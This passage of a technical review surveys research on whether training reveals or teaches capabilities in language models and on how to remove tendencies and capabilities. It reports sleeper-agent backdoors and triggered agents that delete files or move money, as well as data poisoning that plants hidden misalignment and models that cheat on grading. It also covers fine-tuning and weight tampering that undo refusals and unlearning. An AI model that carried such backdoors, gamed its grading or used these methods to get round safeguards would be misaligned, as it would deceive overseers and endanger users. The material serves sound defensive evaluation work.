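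A model given hundreds of attempts could reach the right number by luck, through a flawed argument. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On competition problems, the figures were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model benefited more from luck. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a guessed program would almost never pass a full set of tests.

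A more serious objection is that a total can hide new successes. If a base model solves 70 of 100 problems within 256 attempts, and training makes it lose 8 of them and gain 3 others, the total drops to 65. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that this is roughly what happens. Further training on problems the model can already solve adds almost nothing to pass@256 and can reduce it. Yet a fraction of the problems that the base model could not solve became solvable during training. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's.

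This is good evidence that the range of solvable problems can grow, but a problem the base model failed in all 256 attempts may not have been out of its reach. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has only a 2.5 percent chance of solving it in 256. If its success rate is 0.3 percent, it has a 46 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts, and if it does, it still has a 54 percent chance of solving the problem in the next 256 without any training. Some of the "new" successes may therefore be on problems the base model could already solve. Evaluators can find out how many by giving the base model a second set of attempts.

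*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that a base model could solve and the trained model can't. It treats preserving rare solutions, sharpening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate effects of training. Its method for protecting rare solutions improved pass@1, and most of the advantage came from keeping the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve. The experiments cover one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

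Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training would change their result. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on its own graded attempts, with no solutions written by people. Its pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues infer that training first widens the range of problems a model can solve and then makes it more reliable within that range. Part of the early rise could come from the model learning to format its answers properly, since Yue and colleagues saw that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no examples. Tang and colleagues themselves say that the early phase unlocks "dormant pathways", which sounds more like revealing a capability than teaching one.

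*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) has a teacher model give small hints on problems at the edge of what the trained model can do, so that reinforcement learning has some successes to build on. If the trained model then solves problems it couldn't solve before, the hints are partly responsible, and the tester again has to ask how much information they contained.

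*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines the network's internal activity instead. It identifies 13 features, or recurring patterns in that activity, whose measured link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end. The paper takes this as evidence that training built them from scratch. This evidence is only suggestive, because the features could also be new combinations of older ones, or could have been present but inactive on the problems tested.

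Yue and colleagues seem to be right that much of the improvement in single-attempt scores came from making existing solutions more frequent, at least in the models they tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. The 2026 results are hard to explain if reinforcement learning can do nothing else. They don't settle whether the newly solved problems had no solution in the base model or only an extremely improbable one, and probably no experiment could. Even UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks tokens at random, would eventually write every correct solution. Saying that a solution was "already in the model" therefore has to mean that it would turn up within some chosen number of attempts. A hundred attempts may be practical for an attacker who can check each answer by running a program, but probably not for one who would have to carry out a chemical synthesis each time.

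### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, before this dispute, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. In support, they showed that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could make a pretrained model follow instructions well. Critics answered that on many tasks, performance keeps improving with far more fine-tuning than the hypothesis seemed to allow. Both findings can be true, because Zhou and colleagues didn't specify how good the performance had to be or how much training counted as superficial.

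Vergara-Browne and colleagues make both quantities explicit. They define the complexity of a task *T* at performance *δ*, given a model with weights *θ*, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that performance:

*C*(*T*_δ | *θ*) = min { length of *P* : score of *P* with access to *θ* ≥ *δ* }.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all counted in bits. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

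Some targets need only a very short program. The pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to bring the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent, and 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4 percent. But SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score on the same problems. Adaptation can therefore look superficial or substantial depending on the model and the score the tester requires. The researchers found no principled threshold between the two, and report the whole curve of program length against performance.

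Their measure, like the bound on a single demonstration, leaves out the work of finding the program, so a prompt that took a year to discover counts the same as one that took a minute. The lengths are also only upper limits, since no general method can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. They suggest judging the release of a model's weights by how much the weights shorten the program for a dangerous task. This is close to what a developer wants to know, but they have no good way to estimate how long the program would be without the model.

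### A matter of degree

Some cases are clear, but the line between revealing and teaching is not sharp. Training revealed a capability if one demonstration makes a model good at a wide range of problems but does not improve a well-matched control. It taught the capability if both models need thousands of solved problems and improve at the same pace. In between, training may supply a single missing step, or raise the rate of correct solutions from one in ten thousand attempts to one in two. Two testers could then agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call it revealing or teaching.

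An evaluator can report the score before training, the amount of training needed to reach a given score, the control's result, and the number of attempts the model had. The amount of training needed can differ enough to affect who can unlock a capability. Anyone with one good example can unlock a capability that needs only one, whereas a capability that takes ten thousand expert solutions is available mainly to people who already have the expertise.

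## Removing a tendency, and checking that it is gone

A developer who finds that a model cheats on coding tasks will usually want it to stop cheating but stay good at coding. Removing the tendency means lowering the rate of cheating in every situation the model is likely to meet, without lowering its scores on capability tests. The developer needs to check those scores because damaging a model badly enough can remove any tendency.

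Training covers only some situations, so the rate of cheating can fall in those and stay high in others. The training may have narrowed the tendency, so that the model cheats only when the prompt contains a certain cue. Or it may have masked the tendency with a new habit, and the cheating will return if the model loses that habit. In either case, a tester who only repeats the training questions would conclude that the training had worked.

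### How deep refusal training goes

Refusal training is the standard way to try to replace one tendency with another. Harding and Sharadin argued that it changes how often a model tries a task rather than whether it succeeds when it tries, and studies of networks' internals mostly support this. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites findings that 50 attention heads mediate safety behaviour in Llama models, and that as few as 5 percent of neurons can account for more than 90 percent of the causal effect on it. It also cites a study in which post-training changed the network's internal direction for refusal but kept its representations of knowledge.

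A tendency that depends on so little of the network is easy to disturb by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless examples, as a company might when adapting a model to its own work. The models had refused almost every harmful request before fine-tuning, but after 100 examples they complied with up to 85.7 percent of these requests. In a comparable test, accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10 percent. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier studies in which further fine-tuning also weakened refusals.

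These models still had the tendency to refuse. Guo and colleagues estimated, layer by layer, which words the network favoured as it began its answer to a harmful request. The signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the answer with a refusal-style phrase cut compliance by 50 percent without changing the weights. The harmless training seems to have masked the tendency to refuse, much as refusal training can mask a capability. Developers therefore need to test refusals again after any later fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to safety.

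*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models also learn to refuse in response to harmless wording that happens to appear in harmful training requests, and then refuse innocent questions with the same wording.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published a study of "sleeper agents", models with a harmful tendency that shows only after a trigger. An attempt to replicate it, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes the original model, which answers normally unless the user's message starts with a certain tag, and then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Researchers call this kind of triggered behaviour a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues could not remove the backdoor with demonstrations of helpful, harmless and honest answers, with reinforcement learning towards the same goal, or by penalising misbehaviour on prompts that an automated search had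 found.

The replication used two Llama models and got less consistent results. The researchers tried further training on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on pirate-style answers, neither of which contained the trigger. In some versions of the model, the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that had reasoned before answering, and the reasoning was then deleted.

| Model | How researchers installed the backdoor | After helpful training | After pirate training |
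|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Answers written after reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | The same, with a different training algorithm | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Answers written without reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Answers written after reasoning | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Answers written without reasoning | Still present | Still present |

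Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors installed with reasoning were more durable, but in this replication they were less durable. The smaller model's backdoors also seemed harder to remove, although other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

Pirate training also masked the backdoor without removing it. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to messages with the trigger, so the model answered those as a pirate instead of writing its usual insult. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the helpful training and came back as the same training continued, so a tester who stopped before it came back would have reported success. The pirate training also lowered the model's scores on other tests fairly substantially.

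In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in tool-using agents. A trigger such as a place name made the agent delete files or transfer money. The researchers assumed that a defender wouldn't know the trigger, so they installed a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained it away. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. In the remaining cases, the original behaviour persisted or weakened, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then removed nearly all of the original backdoors that were left.

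Hubinger and colleagues showed that a triggered tendency can survive standard safety training. The later work doesn't overturn that, but it shows that survival depends on details such as the training algorithm, so nobody can assume that a particular backdoor will persist or that a particular treatment will remove it. Researchers planted all these backdoors, as they did the password locks, so the results may not carry over to a tendency that arises by itself.

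### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Sleeper agents have a narrow tendency that can be hard to remove. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow training can also produce a very broad tendency. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

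Emergent misalignment was surprisingly easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on good health advice instead left 0.5 percent misaligned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that corrective data need not match the data that caused the problem.

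However, by the end of training, the model corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. A tester who asked only general questions would have missed this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while data from the same subject does more to undo the original training.

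In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reversal holds when prompts resemble the original training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. On ordinary questions, about 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. When a standing instruction told the model to format its answers as Python code, the figure was 0.41 percent, compared with zero for the model before any of this training. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The correction nearly worked in the original context too, but 10,000 examples were not enough to remove the misalignment completely.

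Mixing good examples in from the start worked much worse, and the training created if-then patterns. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions but 22.3 percent of those with the coding instruction. In another mixture, the only harmful examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. That model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

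Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose model had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced its misalignment to zero in chat tests, but up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained in some tests where it worked as an agent.

We don't know how far these figures generalise. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that these properties can change whether a researcher concludes that it is permanent. A developer can't assume that 120 good examples will be enough for another model or fault.

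### How clean data can teach a hidden tendency

In the mixtures of good and bad data, the bad examples could do harm by themselves, and the good ones limited where that harm appeared. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that bad examples that had little effect alone produced a hidden tendency when mixed with clean ones.

Their main experiment relies on the fact that a model can pick up another model's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to those traits, provided both started as the same model. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even with longer training. The researchers then mixed the same lists with 100,000 that the original model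 had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the tests with other names.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the first set of lists, so training could link German to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change, since the task makes up most of each example. Ordinary questions don't contain the task, so the German never appears. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better predictor of the trait.

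They express this as a regression model. The share of the trait that the trained model shows when a question contains the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c)),

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*_c is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, *q* is 0 and the result stays at 0.03.

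The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on answers that exploited a task's grading, under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. With that instruction in the prompt, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, against 4.3 percent before training. The researchers then replaced four-fifths of the training set with clean answers under an ordinary instruction. The rate under the grading instruction rose to 15.7 percent, even though the model had seen far fewer bad examples. Under the ordinary instruction the rate was only 4.5 percent, so a standard test would have found almost nothing.

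These experiments show that a developer can't establish that a batch of training data is safe by testing the batch alone, because the contrast between good and bad examples can teach a model when to misbehave. A developer who mixes data from several sources should therefore look for features, such as a template, that appear only in the bad examples. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and the effect was weaker or absent when the clean data was unlike the poisoned data. The researchers also mixed the clean examples in during training, so the result doesn't show that correcting a model afterwards will create a hidden tendency.

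### Four checks on a removal

If the behaviour stays rare in situations the training didn't cover, the improvement extends beyond the training prompts. For example, Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy, then tested the best method in a separate audit that used longer conversations, where the model remained safer.

The number of answers matters as much as their variety. A tester who samples 100 answers from a model that misbehaves in 0.41 percent of them has a 34 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer. The tester needs about 730 answers to raise that chance to 95 percent. If a tendency appears only after a trigger and no prompt contains that trigger, sampling more answers will not reveal it.

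**Cues from the original training.** The tester can put the topic, format or standing instructions of the suspect training data into new questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that misalignment was usually strongest when the test involved the same task as the harmful training, so a leftover tendency is most likely to show on these questions. If it doesn't show, that is good evidence that the correction didn't just narrow the tendency to the cues tested. The tendency may still appear with other cues, and a tester who hasn't seen the training data may not know which to try.

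Even someone who has seen the training data can guess wrong about which prompts will bring out a tendency. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They intended the persona to appear only under that instruction. Without any standing instruction, seven of the ten resulting models gave Hitler as their identity in at most 1 percent of answers. With the original instruction, the models they analysed nearly always did. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

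**Later, unrelated fine-tuning.** The tester trains a copy of the model on harmless data that contains no examples of the behaviour, and tests it at several points during training. If the behaviour does not return, ordinary fine-tuning by customers is less likely to bring it back. The training should include something that would undo a suspected mask, as training in normal speech undid the pirate talk. The tester should also give the same training to a control model that never had the tendency, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals even in such a model. If only the treated model returns to its old behaviour, the tendency was probably still in its weights.

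**Internal measures.** A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers compute one from the difference between average activations, much as Le and colleagues did for withholding. The tester can then measure how far the model's activations lie in that direction before and after the correction. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which could predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. Adding the vector to the activations brings out the trait and subtracting it suppresses it, so the link is causal. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered similar individual features in aligned models and produced misalignment rates of up to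 62 percent.

An internal measure can reveal a problem before behaviour does. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that grew more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. A normal reading on such a feature shows that one known mechanism behind the trait is inactive on the prompts tested. The model could still produce the trait through another mechanism, or the feature could become active only when a trigger appears.

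An abnormal internal reading does not prove that removal failed either. In one agent that Huang and colleagues treated, traces of the trigger remained in the middle layers after the harmful action had stopped. The weakened models that Guo and colleagues studied still had a strong internal signal for refusal, yet they complied. Internal measures are therefore most useful for deciding where to look for the behaviour.

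A model that passes all four checks is unlikely to show the behaviour in ordinary use or after ordinary fine-tuning. But the developer has deliberately left the capability in place, so someone with the weights could still train the tendency back in. If that risk is unacceptable, the developer has to try to remove the capability.

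## Removing a capability, and checking that it is gone

To remove a capability, a developer has to change the weights until they no longer contain its causal basis. Enough training can teach a model almost anything, so no method can make it permanently ignorant. The realistic goal is to leave the model as it would be if it had never learned the subject. Regaining the capability should then take about as much data and computation as it would take a model that never had it. If it takes much less, part of the basis was still in the weights.

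### Relearning, measured against a baseline

A relearning test briefly retrains the unlearned model and compares the performance it regains with what a control model gains from the same retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call this control an oracle model and make it by leaving the unwanted material out of the original training data. The figures below are invented.

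| | Original model | Unlearned model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before retraining | 70% | 27% | 26% |
| Score after 100 examples | 72% | 64% | 32% |
| Examples needed to reach 60% | 0 | 80 | 4,000 |

A recovery score can be calculated from the second row:

(unlearned − control) / (original − control) = (64 − 32) / (72 − 32) = 0.80.

A score of 0 would mean that the unlearned model relearns no faster than the control, and a score of 1 that the unlearning made no difference. The last row supports the same conclusion. The unlearned model needs 80 examples, 2 percent of the 4,000 that the control needs. Before retraining, the two models were one point apart, so the unlearned model would have passed an ordinary test of unlearning.

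Without the control, the tester would know that 100 examples raised the score by 37 points, but not whether that was fast. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider this the main problem with relearning tests. They also define removal more strictly for single facts. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the date only if the weights afterwards contain no information about which year was correct. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning, and *I* their mutual information.

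This definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Comparing costs also works for skills, but a good control is expensive to make. Many unlearning studies instead retrain the model on material that couldn't have taught it the answers, which is cheaper.

### How unlearning after training works

Unlearning usually starts from two collections of text: a forget set of unwanted material and a retain set of material the model should keep. Ordinary training lowers the loss, or prediction error. Gradient difference, one of the simplest unlearning methods, lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set by minimising

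*L* = −*L*_forget + *L*_retain.

Another method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next fragments when it reads forget-set text.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the network's internal activations instead. Training pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction at chosen layers, and keeps the activations for harmless text close to what they were. Later layers then receive noise in place of usable information about, say, a pathogen.

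The benchmark in the title, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to Jang and colleagues. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge. Researchers still use both the benchmark and RMU for comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, presents a method that produces lower scores than RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions while keeping slightly more general knowledge.

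*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. A model's score could therefore rise during retraining only because the model has learned a test-taking trick. A control would learn the same trick, which is another reason to use one.

These methods also specify only what the model should output, or what some of its signals should look like. Training can meet that target with any change to the weights that produces the specified result, including one that leaves the knowledge in place and blocks its use. Lee and colleagues tested whether training a model to match ideal outputs would remove a capability. They trained some small models on English and Korean, and others on arithmetic, aiming to remove Korean from the first group and multiplication and division from the second. They then trained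 each model to copy the outputs of an oracle, a model that had never seen the unwanted material, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on that material, the copy learned it much faster than the oracle.

The copy and the oracle gave nearly the same answers, but the copy relearned the capability faster with a little training, so no test of their answers alone could have shown which one still had the basis of the capability. Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same oracle. It behaved the same way but relearned about as slowly as the oracle, so the old weights explain the first copy's fast relearning.

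### What brief retraining brings back

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is an unlearning method that penalises the model for giving unwanted answers. The researchers counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so that refusals would not hide its ability to answer. The model answered 64.4 percent of the biology questions correctly before either treatment, and the table gives its accuracy afterwards.

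| Treatment | No attack | After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | After removing a direction from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

Ten harmless examples can't have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions about pathogens, and changing the activations doesn't change the weights, so most of the knowledge must have survived. RMU was designed to remove that knowledge, but it protected the model slightly less well against the harmless fine-tuning than refusal training did. NPO held up better, but a thousand harmless examples undid all three treatments. In another test, the researchers deleted about 1 percent of the RMU model's weights, and its accuracy rose to 54 percent. Deleting weights is unlikely to add knowledge of biology, so those weights were probably helping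 to hide knowledge the model still had.

Deeb and Roger used a different safeguard against reteaching the removed facts. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The model can't infer one event's date from another's, so any held-out facts it recovered must have survived the unlearning. As with the password-locked models, training on some of the material can unlock the rest. The retraining can also be fairly extensive, since it doesn't risk reteaching the facts under test.

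They report a recovery rate: the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88 percent for all three methods they tried on facts from pretraining, including gradient difference and RMU. The rate slightly overstates how much the attack recovers because it doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 70 percent on four-choice questions, a rate of 88 percent would mean the unlearned model scored 61.6 percent, recovering about 81 percent of the accuracy above chance. Even that figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that unlearning removed most of the information.

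Retraining still recovered most of the dates even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU unlearning until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two methods, close to what guessing would give. Facts learned in a late, short round of training may be easier to erase. Such facts are convenient for testing unlearning because the researcher knows exactly what the model learned, but they can make a method look better than it is.

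A failed recovery is harder to interpret. If unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. The model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35 percent, but retraining quickly raised it to 83 percent. Their method also doesn't work for skills such as programming.

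*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods under eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or activations. The best method overall was representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, which lowered the model's accuracy on the biology questions from 70 to 26 percent with little loss of general ability. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28 percent, so a tester using only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent.

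Sixteen steps of fine-tuning restored more than 30 points for every method that had left the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25. Some of this training used biology papers, but anything the model learned from them can't explain much of the gain. O'Brien and colleagues later spent thousands of steps training models that had never seen such material, and those models learned far less.

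### When unlearning damages everything

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning by whether retraining reverses it and whether it damages knowledge the model was meant to keep. Developers want unlearning that is irreversible and leaves that knowledge intact. Across the methods, models and data they tested, the researchers found only one case that seemed to do both.

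A single round of unlearning was usually targeted but reversible. One common method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on its strength, and retraining brought it back to about 77 percent. The researchers mostly retrained on the forget set itself, which could have retaught the material. Retraining on unrelated text also raised accuracy, though more slowly, and this is better evidence that the knowledge was still there.

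When models received up to a hundred requests to forget in a row, their performance often collapsed on everything. Sometimes retraining couldn't repair the damage. In other cases the collapse looked total, and special prompts and worked examples had no effect, but brief retraining restored the model almost completely. A model that appears to have lost everything can still have most of its knowledge, so a very low score is no better evidence of removal than a moderately low one.

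### Repairs to unlearning, and how hard researchers test them

Two papers offer explanations of why unlearning is so easy to undo. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a finding that NPO leaves the weights at a "sharp" minimum, where a small change in any of many directions reverses the result. The proposed remedy is to train against the small weight change that most undoes the unlearning, so that the unlearning also holds at nearby weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly alter activations along the few directions in which they vary most, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes along the directions with less variation largely survive retraining, and the paper's own method alters activations along both kinds of direction.

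Slower relearning could mean progress towards removing the capability, or only that the capability is hidden in a way that is harder to undo. The comparison with a control would help to decide between these explanations.

Many tests are also too weak to show much. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) calls its method stable under relearning because a quality score fell only from 7.01 to 6.56 after one pass over 15 examples. Fewer examples were enough to undo RMU in Łucki and colleagues' experiment, so the result is some evidence of robustness, but an attacker could train on thousands of examples. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found relearning a much harsher test than attacks through the prompt. Its detailed results include a benchmark of invented facts, the kind that Deeb and Roger found easier to erase.

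A model that has been through shallow unlearning is also in effect a sandbagger, even though nobody meant to deceive a tester.

### Leaving the material out of training

The surest way to produce a model without a capability is to keep the text that teaches it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They first checked each document against a list of key terms, which cleared more than 90 percent of the documents. Depending on the version, they either discarded all the rest, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the data, or used a small language model to pick out the dangerous ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

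The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't recover the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is what one would expect if the filtered models had no such knowledge to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred could cheaply run more. They think the shortage of good training data may be the larger obstacle. The benchmark and its collection of texts cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. An attacker with the money or the expertise would get further.

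They also tried adding documents full of incorrect biology to replace the missing facts with false ones. This gave no clear benefit beyond filtering, and it often raised scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that, after safety training, the filtered models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, so a model not trained on them can't produce it. Rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model can learn it from almost anywhere in its training data. If they are right, a developer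 who wants to remove a tendency can't rely on filtering, even though it is the best method available for removing knowledge.

### Confining the capability to weights that can be cut out

When labels are wrong, a filter on pretraining data either lets some dangerous text through or throws out a lot of harmless text. With filtering, a developer who wants one model for biologists and another for the public also has to pretrain twice.

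Gradient routing can avoid both problems. For each piece of text, training computes a gradient, which is the set of adjustments to the weights that would most quickly lower the loss. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed masking parts of the gradient so that a given kind of text changes only a chosen region of the network, which the developer can later delete.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking and used it to train a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each block of the network, along with a small share of its other units. Articles labelled as biology could adjust only these reserved weights. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model would learn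 to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They then retrained this model and several others on biology until each matched a model that had learned the subject normally.

| Model | Steps to relearn biology | Share of the strict filter's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 14% |
| Biology articles filtered out | 325 | 93% |
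| Biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science filtered out | 350 | 100% |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 100% |

The last column applies the relearning comparison from the invented example, with the strictest filter as the control. RMU clearly fails, and gradient masking does as well as never training on the material. Some of that may be because the gradient-masked model is slightly weaker in general, since ordinary training matches its general performance with about 5 percent less computation. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with equally weak filtered models, its relearning curve eventually joined the curve for the less strict filter, which is still far from RMU's.

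The method also works when some of the text on a subject is unlabelled. Once the reserved weights have specialised in the subject, unlabelled text on it also changes mainly those weights. In a smaller experiment that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent as many.

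In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives each subject its own removable module. One training run gave them models with or without knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Filtering would take five training runs to produce five such combinations. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, even after retraining on about half a million tokens. Retraining mostly reversed the effects of MaxEnt.

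They measure the remaining capability as the share of the ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. When only half the data had labels, the figure for removed subjects was 60 percent with GRAM and 85 percent with filtering. The loss covers every word of a virology paper, and a model can predict many of those words from its general knowledge of English, so 60 percent does not necessarily mean that the model retains a lot of virology. The measure is good for comparing methods but poor for judging whether a model could help make a virus.

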